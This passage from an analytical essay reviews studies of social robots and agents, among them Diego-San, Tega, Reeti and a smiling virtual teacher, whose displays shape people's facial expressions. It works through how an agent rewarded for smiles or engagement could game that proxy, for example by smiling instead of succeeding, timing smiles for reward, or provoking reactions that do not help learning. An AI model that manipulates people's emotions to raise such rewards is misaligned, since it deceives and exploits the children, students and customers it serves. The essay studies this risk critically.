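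In *Adaptive Emotional Expression in Robot-Child Interaction*, Tielman, Neerincx and colleagues measured children's visible reactions as well as their opinions. Eighteen children, nine years old on average, each played a quiz with two Nao robots, which are small humanoids. One robot adapted its voice, posture, gestures and eye colour to the child's emotions and to events such as winning, and the other did not. The children reacted more expressively and more positively to the robot that adapted. Because it adapted all these signals at once, it is impossible to say which of them mattered. A hidden person also judged the children's emotions for the robot. Still, a robot rewarded for cheerful reactions would have earned more reward by adapting, without changing the quiz questions.

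Contagion may weaken when people have to think hard. Liew and colleagues describe three experiments by Tsai, Bowring and colleagues (2012). People reported feeling happier after looking at still images of smiling virtual characters. When the characters appeared in a simulation that required strategic decisions, the effect disappeared, and the smiles did not make people more trusting or cooperative. When the researchers removed the decision, the effect returned but was not statistically significant. Tsai's team proposed that deliberate thinking had suppressed the contagion.

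The evidence for this is thin because it rests partly on that non-significant result, but people's moods also matched the robot's in the imitation game when the task was easy. If the pattern holds, an agent would gain more by smiling at people who are waiting or chatting than at people who are working. It would also help designers who want to use facial expressions as feedback on a task, because the agent's own cheerfulness should affect people's reactions less when they are concentrating than when they are relaxed.

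### Smiles and cheerful words that backfire

Liew and colleagues expected a smiling teacher to improve a lesson. They gave 107 first-year business students a 30-minute introduction to programming from Michael, an animated man with a computer-generated voice. Michael smiled throughout for half of the students and kept a neutral face for the other half. The students then filled in questionnaires and took a test.

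| Average score | Neutral teacher | Smiling teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion (10 to 50) | 28.4 | 25.7 |
| Self-assurance | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Curiosity about the subject (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Willingness to return to the lesson (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Friendliness of the teacher (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Test (out of 12) | 7.1 | 7.7 |

The smiling teacher left students less sure of themselves, less curious and less willing to come back. The drop in positive emotion overall was not quite significant at the 5% level, and the differences in friendliness and test scores could easily be due to chance. Some of the other differences may also have arisen by chance, since the researchers made 13 comparisons, or because the two groups sat in different laboratories. But there was no evidence that the smile made students feel better.

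A second experiment helps explain why. Liew and colleagues showed the smiling teacher to 56 other students and asked them to choose a reason for his smile. Nobody thought he was happy. About 60% thought he was being polite, and about 40% thought he was hiding his true feelings. Those who thought he was polite often found him calming, and one wrote that Michael made them smile and looked like "my dad". Those who thought he was hiding his feelings called the smile forced or creepy, and one wrote that it "feels like he is going to kill me". Several complained that his flat voice did not match his face.

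An agent rewarded for students' curiosity or willingness to return would lose reward by smiling like this and would learn to stop. The effect of a reward for smiles is less clear, because Liew and colleagues did not record the students' faces. The Einstein android made some people smile, though others found it creepy. So a teacher like Michael could, in principle, make students feel worse and still get more smiles from them.

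Michael also smiled in only one way, for half an hour. A learning agent could try a shorter smile, a smile after a correct answer, or a smile with a warmer voice. The failure of Michael's fixed smile is good evidence against that smile, but it only weakly suggests that an agent able to experiment would find nothing that works.

In *Bots with Feelings*, Han, Yin and Zhang (2023) asked people to resolve an imaginary customer-service problem with an agent they believed was either a human employee or an AI. Expressing positive emotion improved evaluations of the service less when people thought the agent was an AI. The researchers attribute this to the AI's cheerful messages making customers feel more positive but also violating their expectations of how a machine should behave. Whether cheerfulness helped or hurt overall depended on the relationship customers expected to have with a service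 agent.

Cheerful wording could lose a chatbot reward under a customer satisfaction score but earn it under a score based on how cheerful the customer's replies sound. The satisfaction score roughly reflects the lift in the customer's mood minus the loss from violated expectations, and this difference may be close to zero or negative. The score based on replies may pick up most of the lift and little of the loss, since a customer can find a chatbot's enthusiasm odd and still answer it politely. Even with the satisfaction score, a chatbot that could tell its customers apart would learn to be cheerful with those who like it.

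### Learners that change how people teach

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided in advance how the machine would behave. When people train a machine, they also adjust their feedback to suit the learner and what they believe it can perceive. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Whiteson, Hung and a colleague, includes an experiment on this in which 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, trained a character in a version of Super Mario. The visitors pressed keys to mark good and bad behaviour while the researchers filmed their faces.

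Some visitors were told that happy and sad faces would also count as reward, although the character learned only from the keys. Some also saw a leaderboard that compared their character's score with the scores of characters that family members or friends were training in the same room. Visitors who thought their faces counted moved their mouths more. Those who saw the leaderboard moved almost every part of their faces more.

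The instruction and the leaderboard each made visitors' faces easier to read. A neural network used two seconds of video around each key press to predict whether the press was praise or criticism, a task where random guessing is right about half the time. The network was right 66% of the time for visitors with neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, 70% with the instruction, 73% with the leaderboard and 78% with both.

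The researchers then simulated training in which the network's guesses replaced the key presses. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* reports that the guesses were only a little better than random feedback in the first three groups. In the group with both the instruction and the leaderboard, the character reached a score of about 10, compared with about 20 when it learned from the actual praise and criticism. Nobody watched or reacted to these simulated characters as they learned. The researchers did not run a live test, partly because a person might smile for reasons unrelated to the agent.

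The instruction made people's reactions more like deliberate feedback. A person who knows that a smile means "good" can smile on purpose when the character does well and try not to smile at anything else. Telling people that their expressions count as feedback may therefore protect against contagion to some extent, though people who were trying not to smile at jokes still smiled more often when they saw someone laugh. However, the feedback is then no longer implicit, and people may tire of giving it, as they tire of pressing keys.

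The leaderboard is more worrying, because it changed people's facial expressions without changing what the character did in the game. A learner that controlled its own display and earned reward for strong reactions could discover that comparing people with their relatives gets a response. This kind of influence is not always harmful. In earlier experiments by the same group, competition led people to give more feedback, and the agents performed better.

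People tend to give less feedback on a task over time. In all four groups at the museum, visitors gave more feedback early on and much less later. Some training methods assume that praise for a correct action falls to zero as the agent learns to do it every time. If smiles at a robot's successes fade in the same way, the robot's own smile becomes relatively more valuable. In the worked example, a success had twice the effect of the robot's own smile (0.30 against 0.15). If people come to expect success after a few weeks and its effect falls to 0.10, smiling is worth more than succeeding. The robot may then earn more by smiling, even if it succeeds less often as a result.

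The opposite could also happen, since people tire of a laugh they have heard many times and might tire of a robot's smile even sooner. Krämer's eight-minute conversations and Michael's thirty-minute lesson were too short to tell which effect fades first.

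## A robot that timed its smiles as infants do

Krämer's virtual agent got longer smiles from people by smiling more often. An agent can also change when it smiles without smiling more, and the best evidence that this works comes from a study of babies. In *Infants Time Their Smiles to Make Their Moms Smile*, Ruvolo, Messinger and Movellan (2015) worked out what goal would best explain the timing of infants' smiles, then gave a robot the same timing and tested it on students.

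### Inferring a goal from behaviour

In optimal control, engineers state a goal and compute the actions that best achieve it. Inverse optimal control infers the goal from the actions. For example, someone who had never seen a thermostat could work out its target temperature by recording the room temperature and when the heating switched on. Ruvolo and colleagues used this method to infer what each infant was trying to get its mother to do, and vice versa.

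They used weekly recordings of 13 mothers playing face to face with their infants, aged 4 to 17 weeks, and analysed only the stretches when the infant was looking at the mother. The analysis of the infants had four steps.

1. Model the partner: estimate how likely a mother is to start or stop smiling in the next moment, given who is smiling now and for how long.
2. Suppose a goal, such as spending as much time as possible smiling together.
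3. Compute the best timing for that goal, if mothers respond as the model predicts.
4. Compare this timing with what the infant did, then repeat with other goals. If one goal fits best, it is the inferred goal. If all of them fit equally well, there is no evidence of a goal.

Ruvolo (2012), in *A Computational Approach to the Study of Social Interaction*, gives a fuller account of the same research. The model divided time into steps of 0.4 seconds and described each moment by whether each partner was smiling and how long they had been doing so, which makes 10,000 possible situations. A candidate goal put a value on time spent with both smiling, only the mother smiling, only the infant smiling or neither smiling. Ruvolo tested 1,331 combinations of values. Since no infant times its smiles perfectly, the model allowed for mistakes:

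P(action | situation, goal) ∝ exp(w × Q(situation, action)).

Here Q is the long-run value, under the supposed goal, of taking the action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. A larger w makes mistakes less likely under the model. Another term accounted for people's tendency to keep their current facial expression. The product of these probabilities over every recorded moment measures how well a goal explains the behaviour as a whole.

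Eleven of the 13 infants behaved as if they were maximising the time when only their mother was smiling, while ten of the 13 mothers behaved as if they were maximising the time when both were smiling. If the results were random, each of the four combinations of who was smiling would appear to be the goal about a quarter of the time.

### Why the infants smiled at all

An infant who wants its mother to smile while it doesn't still has a reason to smile, because a mother whose infant doesn't smile back soon stops. When an infant had just stopped smiling and the mother was still smiling, the infant was most likely to smile again after about one second.

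A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose a mother keeps smiling for four seconds after her baby stops. She then stops too and waits ten seconds before smiling again, unless the baby smiles first.

| Baby's behaviour | Time baby smiles | Time mother smiles | Time only mother smiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never smiles | 0% | 29% | 29% |
| Always smiles | 100% | 100% | 0% |
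| Smiles for one second in every four | 25% | 100% | 75% |

An agent rewarded for every second of human smiling would earn as much by smiling one second in four as by smiling constantly. Any penalty for smiling would make it choose the brief smiles, so a designer could use one to cut a robot's smiling by three quarters without making people smile less.

Adults do seem to stop smiling sooner when a baby doesn't smile back. In *Smiling in time*, Salvadori, Messinger and colleagues (2026) filmed 58 infants with their mothers, fathers and a stranger at four and eight months. Adults ended their smiles at about twice the rate when the infant was not smiling as when the infant was. But an infant's smile did not clearly make an adult start smiling sooner. If adults respond to robots in the same way, rewarding each second of an adult's smile would favour this strategy more than rewarding each new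 smile.

### Other explanations for the infants' timing

The goal that best fits the infants' behaviour may not be the one they had. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses two general weaknesses of inferring goals from behaviour. Several goals can lead to the same behaviour, and the inference depends on an assumption about how goals produce behaviour, an assumption that is never quite right for people. Here the assumption is that a baby a few weeks old plans almost perfectly and has an accurate model of its mother.

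Salvadori and colleagues found that infants ended shared smiles at about eight times the rate adults did. This fits the inferred goal, but the researchers suggest that infants may find smiling together so exciting that they stop to calm down, which would also leave the adult smiling alone.

Infants might also just smile briefly, whatever their mother does. Ruvolo tested this by including goals that were indifferent to the mother's smile. Across all situations, the best of these predicted the infants' behaviour almost as well as the winning goal did (a correlation of 0.68 against 0.73), but the winning goal predicted when infants would start to smile much better (0.50 against 0.00). Salvadori's results on when infants stop smiling give the winning goal weaker support. An infant who wanted its mother to smile while it did not should stop sooner when she is smiling than when she is not. Infants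 did stop sooner, but the difference could have been chance.

As a check, Ruvolo paired mothers with other people's infants at random and repeated the analysis. The random pairs produced a result as strong as the real one about 2% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the infants' timing depended on their mothers' smiles, but much weaker evidence about what the infants wanted. Ruvolo told the university's press office that the methods cannot show whether babies time their smiles consciously.

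### Four versions of Diego-San

Diego-San is a robot with a child's face, cameras in its eyes and an air-powered body. Thirty-two undergraduates each spent four periods of three minutes with it, in varying order. The instructions told them that it could see where their faces were and whether they were smiling. In each period a different program, or controller, decided when the robot smiled:

- The infant controller used the timing inferred from the babies.
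- The replay controller repeated the smiles the robot had made at the previous student under the infant controller, so their timing had nothing to do with the current student's face.
- The mirror controller smiled whenever the student smiled and stopped when they stopped.
- The infant-plus controller used the infant timing but was also more likely to match the student's expression, with a 50% chance per second.

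Software scored the students' smiles from video. The choice of controller clearly affected how long students smiled while the robot was not smiling (F(3,93) = 10.20, where chance alone would give about 1). The table compares the infant controller with the others. With 32 students, a t value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

| Infant controller compared with | Time only the student smiled | Total time the student smiled | Student's rating of the robot |
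|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Longer (t = 2.72) | Longer (t = 3.10) | Higher (t = 2.32) |
| Mirror | Longer (t = 4.78) | No significant difference reported | Lower (t = 2.19) |
| Infant-plus | Longer (t = 3.14) | No significant difference reported | No significant difference reported |

The first column comes from Ruvolo and colleagues and the other two from Ruvolo's thesis. The thesis figures for smiling cover only the second half of each three-minute period, because students often spent the first half testing what the robot would do. The pattern over the full period was very similar.

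The largest difference in the first column is the least informative. A robot that smiles whenever the student does leaves almost no time when only the student is smiling, apart from the half second or so it needs to detect a change. Any controller that sometimes did not smile back would have scored higher on this measure. The infant-plus controller had the same disadvantage to a lesser degree.

Replay is a much better comparison because it removed only the connection between the robot's smiles and the student's. The robot smiled, looked away and flapped its arms as it had under the infant controller, and it still followed the student's face. Students smiled less in total during replay, so their extra smiling under the infant controller came from when the robot smiled rather than how much it smiled.

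This comparison cannot show that the babies' particular timing was special. Any robot that smiled as often and reacted to the student's face might have done as well. Testing this would have required another responsive controller that smiled the same amount but used a different rule for when to smile.

The UC San Diego press release *Babies time their smiles to make their moms smile in return* (2015) claims that the robot got students to smile "as much as possible" while smiling as little as possible itself. The totals do not support the claim about students. They smiled significantly more at the mirror robot than at the replay and infant-plus versions, and the thesis reports no significant difference between mirror and infant. The infant controller got the most smiling only when smiles shared with the robot are excluded.

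### Smiling alone and smiling together

After each period, students rated the robot on 21 scales, such as apathetic to responsive. Their ratings rose with the time they and the robot spent smiling together (a correlation of r = 0.57). None of the other combinations of smiling and not smiling, including the one the infant controller was best at producing, correlated significantly with the ratings. The students liked the mirror robot better than the one with the infant controller.

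This does not prove that smiling together made students like the robot. Students who already liked it may have smiled more, and the mirror controller turned nearly all their smiles into shared ones. Students may also have preferred the extra attention from the mirror robot, which flapped its arms with every smile and never looked away. Under the infant controller, the robot flapped its arms with only half its smiles and looked away about every 20 seconds.

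Responsiveness probably matters too, since students rated the infant controller above replay. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) describes earlier work in which children preferred a robot whose nods and other listening signals responded to them over one whose signals did not.

Designers can aim for shared smiles directly. *Human-robot facial coexpression* describes a robot face that learned to predict a person's smile about 839 milliseconds in advance, so it could smile at the same moment. Judging by students' ratings of Diego-San, people would probably like a robot that smiles simultaneously better than one that uses the infants' strategy.

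If designers counted a person's smile only when the robot was not smiling, to exclude smiles caused by emotional contagion, the robot would learn to smile briefly, stop, and collect the reward while the person was still smiling. The rule would reward the kind of smiling that the infant controller was best at producing, in which the person smiles alone.

### Could a robot learn the timing for itself?

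The researchers inferred a strategy from babies and programmed it into Diego-San. The robot didn't learn anything, and it earned no reward for the students' smiles. The experiment therefore shows that the timing of a robot's smiles can change how much people smile, but not whether a robot would discover such timing itself.

The effect is large enough for a learner to detect. Dividing the t value of 3.10 by the square root of 32 gives a difference in total smiling of about 0.55 standard deviations (d) between the infant and replay versions. When the same people try both versions, the sample-size formula for averages becomes n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², or about 26 people. That is enough to choose between two finished strategies, but finding a good one among all the ways of smiling or not smiling in 10,000 situations would take far more data. A learner could start with something simpler, such as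 adjusting how long it waits before smiling again.

A robot may not need trial and error to learn when to smile. An engineer could fit a model of how people respond to the robot's smiles, set human smiling as the goal, and compute the best timing before the robot meets anyone new. The third step of the infant analysis computed the best timing in this way for each supposed goal.

In *Speech Driven Backchannel Generation using Deep Q-Network for Enhancing Engagement*, Hussain, Erzin and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to time its laughs. They used about ten hours of recorded conversations between pairs of actors, with one actor standing in for the robot and the other for its user. Forty times a second, the agent decided whether to laugh, based on the last second of the user's speech. Its reward was based on how often signs of engagement occurred, including eye contact, prompt turn-taking,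 smiles and laughs.

Two learning methods produced agents that laughed more often than the actors had. The longest human laugh lasted about 9 seconds, while the agents' longest lasted 46 and 198 seconds. No live user was present to react to these laughs. Hussain and colleagues attribute the frequent laughter to the higher average reward in stretches of conversation that contained laughter. But people laugh when a conversation is already going well, so the agents may have learned to imitate a sign of engagement rather than a cause of it.

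*Training socially engaging robots* (2022) later used a similar method to teach an agent when to nod and smile, with the user's engagement as the reward. The agent was then tested on people with an expressive robot head, in a game where the person and the robot shaped a story together. The paper described both the participants' opinions and their measured engagement as encouraging. This is closer than Diego-San to a robot that learns to smile for a reward. But the engagement score combined the person's nods and smiles with eye contact and turn-taking, so a higher score would not by itself show that the robot had learned to make people smile.

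## A robot tutor rewarded for children's facial expressions

Tega, a furry robot about the size of a teddy bear, used people's facial expressions to learn which emotions to display, whereas Diego-San learned nothing from the students who smiled at it. *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016) reports a two-month study in three preschool classrooms near Boston, where Tega helped children aged three to five learn Spanish words. Unlike the EMPATHIC bus, Tega earned its reward directly from human reactions and could change its own expression to get more.

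### Six displays, or none

Each child sat across a table from Tega, with a tablet between them. A cartoon toucan on the tablet presented the Spanish words and showed no emotion. Gordon and colleagues introduced Tega as a fellow learner, and it gave hints and encouragement. Whenever the child finished a task or ran out of time, Tega chose one of seven actions. Six were kinds of emotional display, usually a movement or facial expression with a remark, and the seventh was to show nothing.

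| | High engagement | Low engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Excitement, with praise for the child's effort | Laughter, with a remark that the game is fun |
| Neutral | Thinking, with a remark that a suitcase looks heavy | A remark about wishing to fly |
| Negative | Frustration, with a remark about not knowing what to pack | A yawn, with a remark about being tired |

A phone beside the robot ran Affdex, commercial software that estimates emotions from video of a face. Affdex scored the child's valence from −100 to 100 and the child's engagement from 0 to 100. Tega's program sorted each moment into one of 24 states, using three levels of valence, two levels of engagement, whether the child had touched the tablet in the last five seconds, and whether the child's last answer was right (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24). The reward was

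0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement.

The first part puts valence on a scale from 0 to 100, so the whole reward also runs from 0 to 100. Both parts come from the child's face. The plan for the study, *Learning A Second Language with a Socially Assistive Robot* (Kory Westlund, Gordon and colleagues, 2015), described a reward that also depended on whether the child was using the tablet and answering correctly. In the published formula, these only help to define the state. The robot can therefore earn more from a child who smiles while getting every word wrong than from one who answers correctly with a blank face.

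### One step of learning

Tega learned with a standard method called SARSA, short for state, action, reward, state, action. The program kept a score for each of the seven actions in each of the 24 states, 168 scores in all. Each score estimated how much reward would follow if the robot took that action in that state. After every action, SARSA corrects the estimate:

new score = old score + α × (reward + γ × next score − old score).

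The "next score" is the score of the action the robot chooses in the following state. γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and α, the learning rate, sets how far each experience moves the score. If an action turns out better than predicted, its score rises and the robot becomes more likely to repeat it in that state.

Suppose a child has a valence of 20 and an engagement of 60, which gives a reward of 24 + 36 = 60 points. Tega laughs, and the child's valence rises to 40 while engagement falls to 55. The change in valence adds 4 points and the change in engagement removes 3, so the reward is now 61. If the score for laughing in that state was 60, and we ignore later rewards, the first session's learning rate of 0.5 raises the score to 60.5. The update reinforces laughing, although the child looks less engaged and has not learned another word.

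The reward depends on how the child looks after the display, not on how much the child's face has changed. If the score for laughing had been 65, the same reward of 61 would have lowered it to 63, even though the laugh had helped. Conversely, almost any display earns a high reward when a child is already beaming about a right answer. Tega sorts moments into states and compares displays only within the same state, which corrects for some of this, but the "positive" level covers every valence above 33.

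At first, Tega mirrored the level of valence and engagement that Affdex detected in the child, but with a bias toward negative displays when the child was wrong or not using the tablet. It also explored by choosing actions at random 75% of the time in the first session, 50% in the second, and 25% from the third onward.

### What changed over seven sessions

Gordon and colleagues recruited 34 children. They excluded seven who completed fewer than three sessions, and nine who were still learning English and had not followed the spoken instructions. Of the remaining 18 children, nine used the learning robot and nine used a version that kept its starting scores. The children had up to seven sessions of several minutes each.

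The learned policies moved further from the starting policy with every session and had not converged by the end. They differed greatly from child to child, which Gordon and colleagues take as evidence that Tega adapted to each child. But the policies would have differed even if all nine children had reacted to the displays identically, because Tega tried different random displays with each of them, and at a learning rate of 0.5 a single reaction moves a score halfway to its new value. The distance the policies moved also doesn't show whether they moved toward cheerful displays.

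Between the first and last sessions, the children's average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the fixed one (p = .025). Each average has a standard error of 6, so the rise of 7 could easily be noise, and most of the difference comes from the decline with the fixed robot. The groups did not differ significantly in the first or last session. The 25-point gap corresponds to 5 points of reward. Gordon and colleagues do not report a similar comparison for engagement, which makes up more of the reward, so it is unclear whether the learning robot earned more overall.

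The random choices could account for some of the gap. The learning robot acted at random three times out of four in its first session and one time in four in its last. If children dislike a robot yawning at their successes, their valence would have risen as the randomness declined, even if Tega had learned nothing. Or children may enjoy variety and grow bored with the more predictable fixed robot. A better comparison would have been a robot that made as many random choices but did not learn from them.

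The fixed robot may also have made children gloomier. It kept its bias toward negative displays, so a child who struggled with the words saw it look frustrated or tired more often. If the child caught that mood, their valence would have fallen, and the robot would have mirrored that too. Emotional contagion would then have contributed to the result, but the learning robot would have gained more by dropping gloomy displays than by adding cheerful ones.

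### The yawn that cheered children up

Gordon and colleagues compared each child's facial expression in the ten seconds before and after particular displays by Tega. As emotional contagion would predict, valence fell sharply after a sad display and rose after Tega nodded, leaned in as if interested or made a positive sound.

The yawn is harder to explain. Engagement fell after it, as we would expect if tiredness spreads, but valence rose, and simple contagion does not predict that children will look happier after a negative display. They may have found it funny to see a robot yawn. The formula weights engagement three times as heavily as valence (0.6 against 0.2), so whether a yawn increased the reward depends on the size of each change. A yawn that raised valence by 20 points and lowered engagement by 5 would increase the reward by 1 point, but if it lowered engagement by 10, the reward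 would fall by 2.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the display caused the change. If Tega nodded mostly after right answers, the children might have brightened up anyway. The experiment's data allow a better test, because Tega sometimes chose at random to show a display or to show none. Comparing these random choices within the same state would show the combined effect of the display and its remark.

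Children might smile at an excited robot because they catch its excitement, because it looks silly or because it has just praised them, so a smile alone would not show contagion. If contagion is the cause, a child's expression should become more like the robot's, even when the robot says nothing. If amusement is the cause, a comical frown could work as well as a smile, and the effect should fade as children get used to the joke. If the robot's support is the cause, the effect should be strongest just after a mistake. Gordon and colleagues did not test these explanations against one another.

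The reward is the same in all three cases, but the difference matters for the child, because support might keep a discouraged child trying while amusement might be a distraction. The obvious test would have been to compare how many words the two groups learned. The game adapted its choice of words for every child, so the groups would have differed mainly in the robot's displays. The plan's prediction was that children would learn more with the learning robot. The 2016 paper reports that children learned some of the words, mostly the ones they heard most often, but it does not compare the groups.

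### A version of Tega that could not learn to smile

*A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (Park, Grover and colleagues, 2019), a later study with the same robot, did compare learning. It involved 67 children aged four to six who were bilingual or learning English. Over three months, Tega and the children took turns telling stories.

Here the robot's six possible actions were kinds of sentence, defined by whether the sentence contained a word the child did not know and whether its grammar was below, at or above the child's level. In practice, Tega chose among 81 storybooks according to the sentences in them. Park and colleagues kept its expressiveness the same for all the children who met it, so this version of Tega could not learn to use its face to earn more reward.

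The reward was half engagement and half learning. The engagement half depended on whether the child answered Tega's questions and on how active the child's facial muscles were relative to the child's usual range. The learning half depended on whether the child reused phrases from the story when retelling it, with more points for new words and harder grammar. The table applies the formula to four cases.

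| Child's face | Answers the question? | Retelling | Engagement | Learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very expressive | Yes | Reuses a new word, with grammar at or above the child's level | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Inexpressive | Yes | The same | 25 | 100 | 62.5 |
| Very expressive | Yes | Reuses nothing | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Very expressive | No | Reuses nothing | −25 | −100 | −62.5 |

A child's lively face still raises Tega's reward, but not enough to make up for the child ignoring the questions and remembering nothing. Under the 2016 formula, Tega could have earned close to the maximum reward from the children in the last two rows.

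Before the study, children in all groups got about three quarters of the target words wrong, no better than guessing among four pictures. Afterwards, the error rate was 51% with a robot that adapted its stories, 61% with a robot that followed a fixed curriculum, and 75% with no robot. The difference between the two robot groups was moderately large (d = 0.69, p = .028). Detecting an effect that big reliably takes about 33 children per group, by the sample-size formula for averages. The 2016 experiment had nine per group, so it was probably too small to detect an effect of this size.

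The result is good evidence that adapting stories to a child helps the child learn words. It does not show that facial expressions were a useful part of the reward, because a robot rewarded only for learning might have done just as well. It is also unclear how much the robot's own learning contributed, because the policy had not converged and Tega had tried each combination of state and action fewer than four times on average.

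### Other robots that learn from a user's mood

Iolanda Leite and colleagues built a precursor to Tega using an iCat robot. It played chess with schoolchildren and offered support, such as advice or encouragement, when they seemed unhappy. *Emotion and Memory Model for Social Robots* (Ahmad, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes how the robot learned to choose supportive behaviours that suited each player. Learning did not affect its facial expressions, which followed fixed rules.

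Ahmad and colleagues gave a learning robot more control over its tone. Their Nao robot played snakes and ladders with 24 children aged 10 to 12, once a week for four weeks, and taught them six words of an artificial language each time. After each event in the game, the robot gave encouraging, critical or neutral feedback. It earned 0.25 points for each of four reactions from the child: looking at the robot, showing a happy face, replying aloud, and making a wave or a fist. By the fourth week, the learning algorithm had settled on neutral feedback.

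The robot earned reward for smiles, among other things, but it learned to give neutral feedback rather than cheerful feedback. Smiles were probably a small part of its reward, since in the last game the children looked at it for 258 seconds on average and smiled for only 31. The children also had other reasons to smile, because the researchers had fixed the dice so that every child won the first and third games and lost the other two. They smiled for 40 and 53 seconds in the games they won, and for 30 and 31 in the games they lost. The algorithm learned a single policy from all the children together, and there was no control group, so it may have chosen neutral feedback by chance.

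The study also shows that engagement can rise while learning falls. In the final session, the children looked at the robot for about 50% longer than in any earlier session, but they remembered 4.6 of the six new words, down from 5.7 the week before. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that the children were keen to see the robot one last time and less keen on the test. A robot rewarded for being looked at would have earned its highest reward in this session, despite the drop in learning.

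A more recent design, for assistive robots rather than tutors, comes closest to rewarding cheerfulness alone. *Adaptive Interaction Style Modulation via Reinforcement Learning and Prompted Language Generation* (Tamantini, Beraldo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that chooses between a neutral and an enthusiastic style before a language model writes each reply. The reward is the average valence of the user's detected emotions, and a style counts as a success if the reward is at least as high as on the previous turn.

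If enthusiasm reliably raised a user's valence a little, an enthusiastic reply would succeed after a neutral one, because valence would rise, and after another enthusiastic one, because valence would stay the same. A neutral reply would fail after an enthusiastic one, because valence would drop. The system would soon learn to be enthusiastic nearly all the time. If users found enthusiasm annoying, it would learn to stay neutral instead.

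Tamantini and colleagues have tested only the wording of the replies, using ten sample remarks from users. The enthusiastic replies were longer and more positive, as intended. In one remark, the user doubts that the activity is helping. The neutral reply thanks the user and suggests carrying on, while the enthusiastic one adds reassurance and mentions making things more helpful. Neither proposes a specific change. If the enthusiastic reply made the user look happier, the system would count it as a success even if the activity still wasn't helping.

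Other recent tutors respond to students' emotions without earning reward from them. The robot in *Supporting Productivity Skill Development in College Students through Social Robot Coaching* (2025) adjusts its face and gestures to match the emotion its software detects in a student's typed messages. In *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026), a language model takes a simulated student's facial expressions into account as it explains a problem, although European law now restricts emotion recognition in real schools. These tutors may still cheer students up, but they aren't designed to be rewarded for it. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), a robot does learn during the lesson, but from children who tell it whether its answers are right or wrong, so smiling at them would not earn it more reward.

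## A joke-telling robot rewarded for smiles and laughter

Smiles and laughter are a much more sensible reward for a comedian, whose job is to amuse people, than for a tutor, because a child's smile is weak evidence that a lesson is going well. In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018) used this reward for Reeti, a robot with a movable face that told jokes to one person at a time. They wanted it to learn each listener's sense of humour, but Reeti could also get a laugh by pulling faces and making noises.

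### What earned the reward

Reeti had 108 jokes of three kinds, 19 grimaces and 23 sounds. It could tell a joke with or without a grimace, or skip the joke and make a grimace, a sound or both. That gives nine categories of action, counting each kind of joke separately with and without a grimace. Reeti learned which category to choose, then picked a joke, grimace or sound from it at random to avoid repeating the same joke.

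A webcam and a headset microphone recorded the listener, and software scored smiles and laughter 2.5 times a second on a scale from 0 to 1. Each score was the software's confidence that the person was smiling or laughing, which Weber and colleagues treated as a measure of intensity. They reported that both detectors were about 80% reliable. In earlier tests, their laughter detector had been 84% accurate and a smile detector 79%. For this study, however, they replaced the smile detector with a commercial program, SHORE, and did not report its accuracy with these listeners.

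For jokes, the measurement window ran from the punchline to the end of the action. For grimaces and sounds, it opened as soon as the action began. The reward was

½ × (average smile score) + ½ × (average laughter score),

where the laughter average left out every moment without laughter.

Suppose the window lasts four seconds, which gives ten readings. The smile scores average 0.60, and the software detects laughter in two readings, with scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The average of those two scores is 0.70, so the reward is 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65. Without the laughter, the same smiles would have earned Reeti 0.30. Laughter at the same average intensity for all four seconds would also have earned 0.65, because the reward doesn't depend on how long the listener laughs.

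The window probably favoured faces and noises over jokes, because people can react to a silly face at once but need time to understand a joke. Weber and colleagues noticed that some listeners laughed only after the next action had started. If that action was a grimace or a sound, its window was already open, so the laughter could be counted towards it instead of the joke. The researchers thought that late reactions were rare and that further learning would correct the errors.

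### How Reeti chose its next action

Reeti estimated the value of each category from the listener's current smile score s and laughter score l:

Q = w₁s + w₂l.

Each category had its own weights, w₁ and w₂, which Reeti adjusted as it learned to bring the estimate closer to the rewards that followed. Reeti tried every category once, then chose the one with the highest estimate 90% of the time and a random one 10% of the time.

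Weber and colleagues included the current scores so that Reeti could treat a bored listener differently from an amused one, but the formula makes this difficult. When the listener isn't laughing, l is zero, and the category with the largest w₁ ranks highest whether the smile is faint or broad. If the smile score is also zero, all the categories tie.

Each session had 25 actions. If the robot tried nine categories once each, 16 actions would remain, and only one or two of those would be random. A category that got a poor reaction the first time might not be tried again.

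### Twenty-four students, two sessions

Twenty-four students each had two sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, one with the learning robot and one with a robot that chose at random. Half met the learning robot first. Weber and colleagues told the students that the two programs differed, but not how.

Across both sessions, the learning robot did not earn significantly more reward than the random one. The statistics printed for this comparison contradict each other. A mean difference of 0.0123 with a standard error of 0.0157 gives a t value of about 0.8, but the paper reports 1.714, along with a p value of .022, which would be significant. The paper likely gives the threshold for a one-sided test with 24 people, which is 1.714, in place of the t value. The one-sided p value for a t of 0.8 is about .22, so .022 may be a typo. The conclusion that there was no overall effect seems right.

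Weber and colleagues then compared only the first sessions, in which 12 people met the learning robot and 12 met the random one. The learning robot earned clearly more reward (d = 0.87, p = .02). But they chose this comparison after seeing the full results, and the p value appears to be one-sided, since an effect of this size in groups of 12 gives a two-sided p of about .04. Detecting such an effect reliably takes about 21 people per group, according to the sample-size formula for averages. A companion paper, *Real-Time Adaptation of a Robotic Joke Teller Based on Human Social Signals* (2018), reports only that the learning robot's reward was slightly higher.

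### Did the mood carry over?

People who started with the learning robot stayed more amused in the second session, when their robot chose at random. People who started with the random robot stayed less amused even after theirs began to learn. Weber and colleagues call this a carry-over effect and conclude that first impressions matter more than later adaptation.

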